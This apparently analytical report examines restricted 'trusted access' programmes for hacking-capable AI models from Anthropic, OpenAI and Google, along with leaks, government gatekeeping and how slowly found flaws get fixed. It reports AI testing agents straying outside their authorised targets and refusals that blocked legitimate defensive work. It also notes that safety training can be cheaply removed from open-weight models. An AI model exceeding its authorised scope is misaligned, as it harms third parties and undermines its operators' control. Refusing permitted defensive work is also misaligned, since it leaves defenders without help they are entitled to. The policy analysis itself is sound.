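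| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| What it unlocks | Investigating break-ins, analysing malware, confirming that flaws are real | Penetration testing, writing exploits and other attack tools | Attack tests on critical systems such as power grids and transfers between banks |
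| Main checks | Identity, type of work, login security | The team's record, background checks, company-controlled devices | The same, plus authority to test such systems and a need for more access |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Programmers at the booking company can use a public model to review their code or install fixes without approval. If the filters stop them from confirming that a suspected flaw is real, they can apply for Defense Access. To have the model write a full exploit and attack a copy of the system, they would need Red Team Access, and a small company might not qualify. An in-house team has to document the company's security programme, for example with a recognised certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. It also has to prove its testers' skill and confirm that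 someone with authority over the systems approves every test in advance.

The booking company could hire a testing firm instead. The firm would need its own approval for Red Team Access and a second approval to work for clients. The booking company could receive only finished work that the firm's staff had reviewed, and could never use the model directly.

Anthropic bans some uses in every tier, including extortion, mass destruction of data, physical damage and attacks that knock a service offline. Approval does not change its safeguards in other fields, such as biology.

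Anthropic normally keeps participants' conversations to watch for misuse. An early application form, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organisations that had arranged for Anthropic to store nothing. Organisations with an exemption for Fable or Mythos can now join without stored records, as long as they use the models only for internal work. This gives them a less restricted model while reducing Anthropic's view of how they use it.

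Anthropic enforces some requirements through software. For example, if an organisation exceeds its limit of 75 or 25 users in Anthropic's developer console, all of its workspaces lose the extra access until it is back within the limit. Applicants attest that they meet other requirements, such as background checks and controls on network traffic. Certificates and published discoveries are good evidence that a firm exists and is competent, but weaker evidence of what each of its employees intends to do.

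Access has widened since April, when about 50 organisations could use Mythos Preview. By November, an independent researcher with a paid subscription and a government ID could apply to use Mythos 5.2 for defence and might get an answer in two days. Anthropic has in effect staged the release within its trusted access programme, admitting people it knows less well at each step.

### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

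OpenAI opened its programme to more users sooner. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, and offered $10 million in credits for defensive work. OpenAI argued that defenders should get its best tools first because other developers would soon offer many models with strong hacking skills, some of them open-weight.

In April OpenAI added GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refused fewer requests and could help with reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). TechRadar's *'Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense'* reported that OpenAI was expanding the programme to thousands of verified users. Anthropic's project had about 50 organisations at the time, though each could have many users.

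By 22 June, OpenAI had also agreed trusted access partnerships with the governments of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, and with European Union institutions, all within about a month, according to its *Daybreak* (2026).

In August OpenAI divided the programme, by then called Daybreak, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and responding to break-ins. Daybreak Red is for authorised work that resembles an attack, such as penetration testing and writing exploits. It includes models that OpenAI has trained specially for security.

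An individual who wants Blue must be an adult with a paid plan, pass an identity check and log in with a physical security key. Organisations apply separately and describe their security work and intended use of the model. Only organisations can apply for Red, which requires stronger verification and tighter account controls. OpenAI also warns that no contract or purchase guarantees access.

What each tier unlocks depends on the model, as OpenAI's rules from November 2026 show.

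| Model | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

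Blue customers can choose between the newest general models, with the same safeguards as everyone else, and an older model that refuses less. OpenAI says it is working on giving them access to the less restricted version of Astra.

Approved users of the newer models also have to switch on the extra access. If a programmer with Red approval works on an ordinary website without switching on Daybreak access, the model keeps its standard safeguards. As a result, fewer tasks run with reduced safeguards, which matters because an agent can overstep even when its user is honest.

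OpenAI monitors how customers use Daybreak, limits them to approved purposes and requires legal statements from them. It strongly encourages customers who use Codex to turn on a mode that checks actions needing extra permissions before they run and can block destructive ones. Customers may not resell their access or build it into products for others unless they join a separate partner programme.

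### Willingness and skill

Test results OpenAI published in August also show how much difference an access tier makes for advanced security requests, such as building exploit chains or getting past login checks.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

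Blue switches off the external filters on GPT-5.6 Sol, but this raised the completion rate on a test of advanced requests by only half a percentage point. Even without the filters, the refusals that OpenAI trained into the model stopped 98% of the requests. Blue can still help defenders a lot, because the filters also block more routine work, which the test doesn't cover.

The percentages measure willingness rather than skill. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber, which it previewed in May, mainly to refuse less, and did not expect it to beat the ordinary GPT-5.5 on every security test (*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, 2026).

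The full version in June was also meant to be more skilled. It scored 39.5% on ExploitGym, compared with 25.95% for GPT-5.5. The gap was smaller on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known vulnerabilities (85.6% against 81.8%). Fewer refusals may explain part of these gaps.

How often a model agrees to attempt a request can matter more to a user than how skilled the model is. If GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber each succeeded at 60% of the requests they attempted (an invented figure), then out of 1,000 advanced requests, Sol with Daybreak Blue would attempt 20 and succeed at 12. GPT-5.6-Cyber would attempt 950 and succeed at 570. Approval for Red would give the user almost 50 times as many working results from an equally skilled model. A thief with a Red account would gain as much, so OpenAI's choice of whom to approve matters a great deal.

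GPT-5.5-Cyber still refused more than four in ten of these requests, and OpenAI says security researchers had complained about its persistent refusals. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates from frontier models in general.

### GPT-6 Cyber and authorised scope

OpenAI's next security model, GPT-6 Cyber, followed on 5 November 2026. Researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity vulnerabilities in Firefox. They also wrote working exploits for 948 Linux kernel vulnerabilities, 588 of them previously unknown, according to *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026). That was more than five times as many Linux vulnerabilities as in a July study with GPT-5.6 Sol. The Linux exploits could let someone with an ordinary account on a machine take full control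 of it.

OpenAI at first limited the model to selected Red customers and planned to extend it to all of them over the following weeks. An approved organisation that connects its own software to the model must do so from a registered internet address, so a stolen access key alone isn't enough to get in. An organisation that has arranged for OpenAI to store nothing must also use Private Safety Processing, the system that checks for misuse without revealing the text.

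Vetting customers doesn't stop an agent from straying outside its permitted targets, which happened to most testers with AI in the trial by Yu and colleagues. To reduce that risk, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to find and confirm vulnerabilities "while staying within the scope that researchers set" (OpenAI, *GPT‑6 Cyber*).

Suppose the booking company asks an agent to attack a test copy of its software, and the agent finds a working password for a real clinic. A model trained to respect its scope should leave the password alone. That training offers less protection against a dishonest customer, because the customer sets the scope. A thief can bring the clinic within scope by falsely listing it as an authorised target. Security therefore requires both good behaviour by the model and careful checks on customers.

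OpenAI advises Daybreak customers to run security work in isolated environments, without access to sensitive systems or the open internet, and to test regularly whether the isolation holds. This advice doesn't rely on the model's training either. It is sound given that OpenAI's own isolation failed in the Hugging Face incident, but each customer has to carry it out.

### Selling the results without the model

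Some organisations could benefit from a dangerous model without using it directly. In August 2026 Anthropic began running its code-scanning product, Claude Security, on Mythos 5. A business customer selects code that it owns and gets a list of suspected flaws, each with severity and confidence ratings and a suggested fix. A person has to approve every fix. The customer can't ask Mythos for anything else, such as an exploit for one of the flaws.

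Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users can steer the model directly. On that basis, Anthropic is also working with security companies to build Mythos 5 into their products. OpenAI had started a similar partner programme with GPT-5.5 in June. It lets companies such as Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks use the model in their products without giving their customers direct access to it.

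This could suit a dental clinic well. The clinic has no security staff to go through an approval process, but it may already pay a company to protect its computers, and that company can use the model on the clinic's behalf.

A thief who scanned someone else's code could still use a list of its flaws, but would have to write the exploits some other way, which usually costs more than finding the flaws. This protection weakens as other models that can write exploits become easier to get.

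Access to scan results doesn't help maintainers who can't afford the scans or don't have time to act on the findings. Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that repair open-source software or automate the work. OpenAI pays security researchers to check the reports for duplicates and false alarms before maintainers see them.

### Google's Fairwind Program

Several months later, on 2 September 2026, Google introduced a similar arrangement called Fairwind. Flynn (2026) describes it in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* as a limited-access programme for governments and trusted partners. At the start of October, Google released its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, to selected defenders through Fairwind, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*.

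Google gave the defenders Argon first and without its cybersecurity safeguards, while developers, businesses and consumers had to wait, according to *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026). Google's approach combined a staged release with trusted access. OpenAI and Anthropic warn approved users that they may still meet some refusals or blocks.

Google also restricted Gemini 4 Carbon, which it announced at the end of October, to vetted defenders for now. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model* that it scored 88.2% on SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding vulnerabilities in complex software and proving that they are real. GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 69.8% in June, although companies may run such tests differently.

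By November, three leading developers were reserving their most permissive security models for vetted users. A company that publishes open-weight models can't do the same. It can choose who gets a model first, but once anyone can download the model, the company has no accounts to check or close.

### Leaks and delays

Restricted access has already failed at least once. People without authorisation used Mythos Preview while Anthropic was limiting it to chosen partners. Anthropic had also accidentally revealed the model's existence in March, when it made public a draft announcement that described Mythos as far ahead of other models at hacking.

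Leaks become more likely as a programme grows. If each organisation has a 1% chance per year of letting an outsider in, and these chances are independent, then

chance of at least one leak in a year = 1 − 0.99*ⁿ*,

where *n* is the number of organisations. For the 50 or so initial Glasswing partners, this gives about 39%. For 200 it gives 87%, and for 2,000 a leak would be practically certain, with about 20 expected each year. (The 1% is invented, and careful organisations could do much better.) A developer that expands its programme therefore has to plan for leaks as well as try to prevent them.

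The damage from a leak depends on whether an outsider gets into an approved account or copies the model itself. Every request from an account still goes through the developer's computers, so the developer can notice the activity and close the account. A thief with a copy of the model could run it indefinitely without supervision.

This helps explain why developers pay so much attention to logins. OpenAI has required physical security keys for new individual applicants since September, and gave existing users until 1 October to get one. These keys resist phishing because a fake website can't capture a login that works elsewhere. Anthropic requires organisations with Defense Access to replace the keys that connect their software to Claude at least every seven days. With weekly replacement, a key stolen at a random moment would work for three and a half days on average. From 15 December, Anthropic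 will ban long-lasting keys in this tier and require logins that resist phishing.

Restricted access also fails when an honest defender can't get in. Anthropic says reviews for Red Team Access are taking longer than its two-week target because of high demand. Applicants who qualify for a lower tier get that one in the meantime, but a penetration tester waiting for approval to write exploits may still have to use a different model or postpone the test. Stricter checks reduce the risk of leaks but increase these delays, so a developer has to consider both when deciding how strict to be.

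### The government chooses the customers

In June 2026 the US government began to influence who could use new models. An executive order by President Donald Trump set up a framework for the government to examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before public release. The order described developers' participation as voluntary, and officials were still working out the details.

Anthropic had no such choice that month, when the Commerce Department's export controls led it to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline.

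On 26 June, the government let a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again. The same day, OpenAI announced that, at the administration's request, only government-approved customers could use GPT-5.6 Sol. There were about 20 of them at first, and OpenAI did not name them, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

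The more dangerous of Anthropic's two models thus came back first, while Fable 5, with its filters, stayed offline a few days longer. This order makes more sense if the aim was to control who had access rather than to limit what people could do with a model, since officials can vet a small group of organisations but not the general public.

OpenAI complied but objected to making government approval "the long-term default". It called the restriction a temporary step towards a wider release. It also argued that GPT-5.6 Sol was better at helping people find and fix vulnerabilities than at carrying out attacks, though it accepted that the model could pose unforeseen risks when combined with other tools. Anthropic also complied, but maintained that much weaker models could do what had alarmed the government about Fable 5.

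The White House described its role as collaboration with the developers. David Sacks, an investor who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, partly blamed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Sacks said Amodei had come to Washington in April and alarmed everyone by calling Mythos a cyber weapon, though Sacks granted that the warning had some truth.

Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that political appointees were deciding "company by company" who could use the newest models, without any law or oversight. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry believed the action against Fable had a factual basis. He had read an analysis of the research behind the action, but he also works for a company that sells AI security products.

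Trahan's objection seems strong however serious one thinks the danger is. Applicants to Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes can read what they have to prove, and Anthropic lets them reapply after seven days. In June, by contrast, the government was deciding who could use GPT-5.6 Sol before it had finished its framework for vetting models.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol more widely in July, but the government stayed involved. When Astra came out in September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Fortune (2026) that the company had gone through its "standard testing process" with the government. He declined to explain the process. Anthropic and the US government now jointly review every application for Specialized Access.

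### Anthropic's pause on general release

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. He also announced the six-week delay in training the company's next model. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

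The pause resembles Anthropic's decision about Mythos Preview in April, but it covers all new frontier models instead of one. It applies only to the general release of new models, so customers can keep using Fable 5.2, which came out earlier that month. Approved defenders could also still get a new model through trusted access, either before the public gets a filtered version or even if the public never gets one.

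The pause has no fixed end date and will last until Anthropic's filters have improved enough. An open-ended pause makes sense because nobody knows how long better filters will take to build. But Anthropic decides when the improvement is sufficient, and it loses sales of its newest models every month it waits.

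## Whether restricting access makes software safer

A developer that holds a model back loses sales, and honest users go without it. The usual justification is that the delay gives defenders a head start. That argument has five premises:

1. For a while, attackers can't get an equally capable model elsewhere.
2. Defenders with early access find serious flaws that they would otherwise have missed.
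3. Software makers write fixes, and users install them, before attackers catch up.
4. Few attackers get into the restricted model.
5. The people left out lose less than everyone else gains.

Defenders' head start does little to make software safer if attackers already have a similar model or if nobody fixes the vulnerabilities the defenders find, even when the other premises hold.

### How long the capability stayed scarce

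On 2 June 2026 Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. It warned that these companies could release their models without safeguards against misuse.

When Anthropic made the forecast, a rival model, GPT-5.5, had already matched Mythos Preview on AISI's tests. But the public version of GPT-5.5 had safeguards, so attackers couldn't easily use its full ability. Defenders lose their head start when attackers can get similar ability without effective safeguards, most likely from an open-weight model.

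| 2026 | Event | Time since Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and restricts it | |
| 30 April | AISI publishes similar scores for GPT-5.5 | 3 weeks |
| July | Moonshot, a Chinese company, releases Kimi K3 | 3 months |
| November | Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 7 months |

Kimi K3 did not end the head start. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested it in July, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) puts it well below the leading US models. On ExploitBench's 41 browser flaws, K3 never managed to run its own code, while the best models did so on an average of 20. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best models.

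K3 did finish the whole network attack once in ten attempts. Only four publicly released models had done so before, all of them closed. In July, an open-weight model could sometimes get through a weakly defended network but couldn't write a complete browser exploit. The comparison also overstates how useful the closed models would be to a thief, because the testers had switched off safeguards that a thief would still face. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks.

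AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, also from July, estimated that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the closed ones, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. A full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a similar gap for GLM-5.3 on a broader index of hacking tests.

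The head start on Mythos-class models ended in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the old ones, and that neither could finish AISI's hardest network. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and five months after it released Mythos 5.

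Anthropic's forecast was therefore about right, but slightly too late on the most important part, because a downloadable model of this class appeared about a month before the forecast window opened. It is harder to judge whether "many" companies had a model of this class by then. OpenAI and Moonshot clearly did, and Google and DeepSeek probably did.

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot tried to limit the model's hacking skills by removing material related to cyberattacks from its training data before the open release. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, a version trained with that material solved 90.5%, and Kimi K3 solved 33.3%. Removing the material thus took away less than 10 points of a 57-point improvement over Kimi K3, which fits the view that hacking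 ability comes mostly from general progress.

### A small model with expert help

Critics of restriction also object that an attacker may not need a strong model. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* with a model that runs on an ordinary laptop. It has 1.2 billion parameters, while Kimi K3 has more than 2,000 times as many.

The researchers wrote a small program of about 550 lines and planted nine vulnerabilities in it. They then gave several copies of the model a lot of expert help: hand-written patterns for spotting suspicious code, hand-made test inputs, and a standard tool that detects memory errors while a program runs. This system found all nine flaws in about four minutes.

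Without the hand-made parts, the model did not find any of the nine flaws by making the program fail. It pointed to the right line of code for two and correctly named the type of flaw for one.

Opponents of restriction can cite the result because the model was the same both times. If the system built around a model can raise its score from zero to nine, a government that restricts access to one famous model controls only part of the danger. Supporters can cite it because experts built that system. Most would-be thieves couldn't build one, and would have only the model, which found nothing on its own. A frontier model is dangerous partly because it supplies the expertise they lack.

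Riegler and colleagues reply that policy on AI hacking targets state-backed groups and organised criminals, who already employ experts, and that anyone can copy such a system once someone publishes it. They still consider restricting models necessary, but not sufficient.

The experiment is weak evidence for either side. It included no frontier model, so it can't show what restricting one achieves. The researchers also acknowledge that they improved their system over five versions while testing it against the same nine flaws. Even in the successful run, conventional software did nearly all the work and the small model contributed almost nothing. The model's one credited discovery duplicated what another part of the system had found.

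AgentFlow, a project described by Riegler and colleagues, is better evidence for the critics' case. It used an open-weight model and automatically searched for a better harness. It found ten previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser, two of them critical, and the browser's maker confirmed all ten. The search took seven days on 192 graphics chips. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, that would cost about $65,000, which a criminal organisation could afford but a lone thief probably couldn't. A good harness can therefore shorten defenders' head start, mostly over attackers who have money and skill.

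### Whether defenders find flaws that matter

By late May, about 50 Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software. Several told Anthropic they were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before.

Anthropic had separately used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model rated 6,202 of its findings as high or critical severity. Reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and found that 90.6% were real vulnerabilities and 62.4% were of high or critical severity. One was in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. It would have let an attacker set up a fake bank website that looked genuine to a visitor's browser.

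These discoveries are valuable, but the premise also requires that defenders would otherwise have missed them, and in at least some cases they would not have. VulnCheck noted in June that the security company AISLE had found and fixed a flaw in OpenSSL, another encryption library, well before Anthropic reported it. By September, VulnCheck had counted 18 findings that someone had fixed before Anthropic told the maintainers.

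Such overlaps suggest that defenders could have found some of the flaws without a restricted model. They also suggest that attackers could find them, which makes repairing them more urgent, because a flaw that nobody else would ever discover does little harm if left unrepaired.

VulnCheck had traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic by November and knew of attacks on only two, according to *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The count alone doesn't show whether the fixes came in time or attackers would never have bothered with most of these flaws.

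### Why fixing lags behind finding

A head start helps only if people use it to repair software. If they fix half of the remaining flaws every *h* months, then

share fixed during a lead of *L* months = 1 − 0.5^(*L* ÷ *h*).

If defenders fix half of the remaining flaws every three months, a six-month lead lets them fix 75% of the flaws, while a one-month lead lets them fix about 21%. Restricting access can therefore be worthwhile or nearly useless, depending on how long the restriction lasts and how fast defenders fix flaws.

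Open-source projects have worked far more slowly than that. On 23 May, Openwall (2026), which hosts a mailing list on open-source security, quoted Anthropic's public tally: the company had reported 1,596 flaws to maintainers and knew of 97 fixes. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of 629 fixes. Between those dates, it reported 3,491 more flaws and learned of 532 more fixes, so the number of reported flaws with no known fix roughly tripled.

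During that time, maintainers fixed about 3.3% of the outstanding flaws each month. At that rate, fixing half of them would take about 21 months.

| Length of lead | Half fixed every month | Half fixed every 3 months | Half fixed every 21 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 50% | 21% | 3% |
| 3 months | 88% | 50% | 9% |
| 6 months | 98% | 75% | 18% |
| 12 months | over 99.9% | 94% | 33% |

The 21-month figure is rough and probably too pessimistic. Anthropic misses some fixes because maintainers don't always announce them. Maintainers also seem to fix the worst flaws first, since 75 of the 97 fixes in May were for high- or critical-severity ones.

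In May, Anthropic said the number of fixes was low partly because maintainers normally get 90 days to fix a flaw before anyone publishes the details. That explanation is now much weaker. Even if all 629 fixes had gone to the 1,596 flaws Anthropic had reported by May, about 60% of those flaws would still have been open, as far as Anthropic knew, more than five months later.

Maintainers had fixed between 4% and 12% of the flaws they knew about, depending on whether the correct count of fixes is VulnCheck's 217 or Anthropic's 629. VulnCheck's count, reported in Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), comes from a separate public ledger that seems to lag behind Anthropic's tally. VulnCheck compares its 217 fixes with 37,966 findings, which gives a much lower rate of 0.6%. That comparison is unfair to the maintainers because most of the findings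 are suspected flaws that Anthropic had not yet reported to anyone, and outside reviewers had checked only 6,376 of them, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026).

Another problem is that Anthropic has yet to report about 33,000 of its findings. At its average pace between May and November, it would need more than four years to report them, and it is finding new ones faster than it reports them. VulnCheck counted nearly 12,000 more findings since September but only 15 more fixes.

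### The load on volunteer maintainers

Pesoli and colleagues write that a maintainer who receives a report may have to work out how unfamiliar code behaves, decide whether an attacker could control the input, check which versions have the flaw, make sure a fix breaks nothing else and coordinate a release. Anthropic found that a serious flaw takes two weeks to fix on average. Its November tally averages seven or eight reports per project, so a single volunteer who fixed them one after another at that pace would need about 15 weeks.

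Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Others asked for reports immediately, even unchecked, and by late May Anthropic had sent 1,129 unchecked reports. These reach maintainers sooner but leave them to sort out the mistakes. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl rejected 19 of 34 published reports from an Anthropic scanner that sends reports unchecked.

*Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic plans a 30-day disclosure period for high- and critical-severity flaws from January 2027. A shorter deadline may push large companies to act sooner, but a volunteer who can't finish a fix in time may see the flaw's details published first.

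Companies that own their code and pay their programmers have done much better than open-source projects at fixing vulnerabilities. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, business customers used it to fix more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, over three times as many as the open-source fixes Anthropic knew of after seven months. Anthropic also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, though some may have been minor.

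A fix also protects users only once they install it. If programmers have fixed 75% of the flaws and 60% of users have installed each fix, only 45% of the flaws across all users' computers have been removed. The people who run the dental clinics' computers therefore need part of the head start too, so that they can install the fixes.

The premise that fixes arrive in time therefore holds reasonably well for large software companies and poorly for volunteer projects. Restricting access can still help those projects, because an unpatched flaw does less harm if attackers can't find it. But more people to make repairs would help them more than a longer delay. Todd (2026), in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, reported the same view from security experts in October, when Anthropic was giving more defenders access.

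### Leaks and copies

Outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview, so the case for restricting access can assume only that few attackers get in, not that none do. Even so, a developer can cut off the intruders it catches if the model runs on the developer's own computers.

A developer cannot control a copy of its model that someone has downloaded. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests before publishing the weights, but anyone with a little skill and money can undo that training. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter open-weight model for less than $200 of computing.

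An equally good open-weight model is therefore a greater threat to restricted access than a stolen login, because however strictly Anthropic checks its own customers, it can't control what Moonshot publishes.

### Who gets left out

People outside the access programmes still get some of the benefit. When a Glasswing partner fixes a flaw in Linux or Firefox, every clinic that uses the software can install the update for free.

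But the company that makes the dental booking software gets no help with its own code this way. It may be too small for the strictest approval process, and no partner has a reason to inspect a program that only dentists use. Cheaper exploits also give attackers more reason to target neglected programs like this one. Between April and August, small firms mostly had to rely on weaker public models. By autumn, they could buy scans by Mythos 5 or apply for the least demanding access tier.

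Pesoli and colleagues worry that attackers and rich defenders will both search code cheaply for vulnerabilities, while the volunteers who maintain open-source software can't afford similar searches and have to deal with whatever others find. Free access for maintainers would answer part of this objection, but it wouldn't give them more time to fix the problems.

Countries that have access to a model can also lose it. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that when the US government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, businesses and government users in allied countries lost both models without warning or any remedy under their contracts. They argue that any country without a leading AI developer now depends on a foreign government for part of its defence. They recommend guaranteed access by treaty or contract, shared regional computing and open-weight models as a backup.

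Glasswing's expansion abroad and OpenAI's agreements with allied governments partly weaken this objection. Woodward and Rogoyski also think the danger lies mostly in the future, because most successful break-ins still exploit basic failings. Even so, an agreement is a poor way to protect a power grid if another government can override it in a day.

### The charge that restriction serves the developers

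When a company says its product is too dangerous to sell, it also advertises how powerful the product is. Woodward and Rogoyski connect such announcements to the developers' finances. The companies carry heavy debts and need investors to keep paying for training, and no developer has a lasting technical advantage, so each has a reason to look like the leader.

A related criticism concerns market power, because the developer decides who gets a head start, and in April Anthropic mostly chose very large companies. Riegler and colleagues add that if outsiders need a developer's permission to test its model, the developer controls the evidence about its own claims. Schneier (2026) made a similar complaint in June in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objecting that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without publishing details. He welcomed the discoveries but found something "fishy" in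 the data, since almost none of the flaws had fixes.

AISI's tests and Epoch AI's review support fairly well the claim that Mythos Preview was especially dangerous, at least for writing exploits, so the announcement was largely accurate even if it was advertising.

Anthropic also gave up sales and handed out large credits. This may have been a smaller sacrifice than it seemed, because the company was short of computing capacity and might not have been able to serve many more customers. Better evidence against the charge that it wanted only publicity is that it publishes how many flaws have been reported and fixed. Its critics' most damaging numbers come from its own pages, and it could have published only the number of flaws found.

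None of this rules out a commercial motive, and a restriction can make money and still protect people. The motive matters most when outsiders can't check the company's claims, such as how many flaws its partners have fixed in their private code. Anthropic has published examples of fixes, such as Mozilla's repairs to Firefox, but has not published a total.

### The case for broad release

The opposite policy would give everyone strong models quickly. The best argument for it is that although criminals will use them too, they will soon have such models anyway, defenders greatly outnumber them, and restriction keeps defenders from using their advantages. Defenders own the code, can search it before anyone else sees it, and can change it without permission.

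Claude Security's early results support this, since its customers fixed those 2,100 vulnerabilities with Opus 4.7, which Anthropic sold to the public. If repairs are the bottleneck, letting a million programmers check their own work may improve security more than letting 200 organisations search with a stronger model.

Defenders also need models in emergencies, when they have no time to apply for access. Hugging Face had this problem when commercial models refused to help it analyse the July break-in.

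Zhuo and colleagues make the theoretical case for this position, arguing that refusals, filters and access controls all fail against someone who runs an open-weight model, so defenders have to master AI attacks before criminals do. But they don't want everyone to have the strongest attack tools. They would keep agents trained for attack inside closed, audited test networks and use what those agents learn to train others that can only defend.

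A simple model shows what the disagreement turns on. Suppose there are 100 dangerous flaws, 60 of them in software whose makers have early access and 40 in software whose makers don't. Anyone with the model fixes half of their remaining flaws every three months, and nobody can start without it. One flaw that stays open for one month while attackers have an equally good model counts as one flaw-month of exposure. (All these figures are invented.)

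| Policy | Flaw-months of exposure |
|---|---|
| Everyone gets the model at once | 433 |
| Six-month restriction; attackers have nothing as good until it ends | 238 |
| Six-month restriction; attackers have an equal model from the start | 673 |

Restriction cuts exposure by 45% if attackers have to wait. If they don't, it raises exposure by 55%, because the outsiders spend six months undefended. On these assumptions, restriction reduces expected exposure as long as the chance that attackers already have an equal model is below about 45%. The benefit is smaller when repairs are slow. If it takes 21 months to fix half of the flaws, as the open-source figures suggest, a successful six-month restriction reduces exposure by only 11%.

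By this reckoning, the evidence favoured restriction in April 2026, because no open-weight model came close to Mythos Preview. By late November, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, so withholding a model of that class from honest users gave much less protection. The outsiders could download it too, so they would lose less than the table's last row suggests. The case for restricting a model now depends on it being clearly stronger than the best open-weight one, and weakens as open-weight models catch up.

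Restricting a model for too long is also easier to correct than publishing its weights too early. A developer can never withdraw published weights, but it can lift a restriction the next day, although that does not recover the months of lost repairs.

The case for broad release doesn't depend on making every ability public, either. Most repairs require only a model that finds flaws and suggests fixes. A public model that searches code for flaws but refuses to write exploits, as Fable now does, gives most programmers what they need. It is less useful to penetration testers and anyone who must prove to a sceptical maintainer that a flaw is real.
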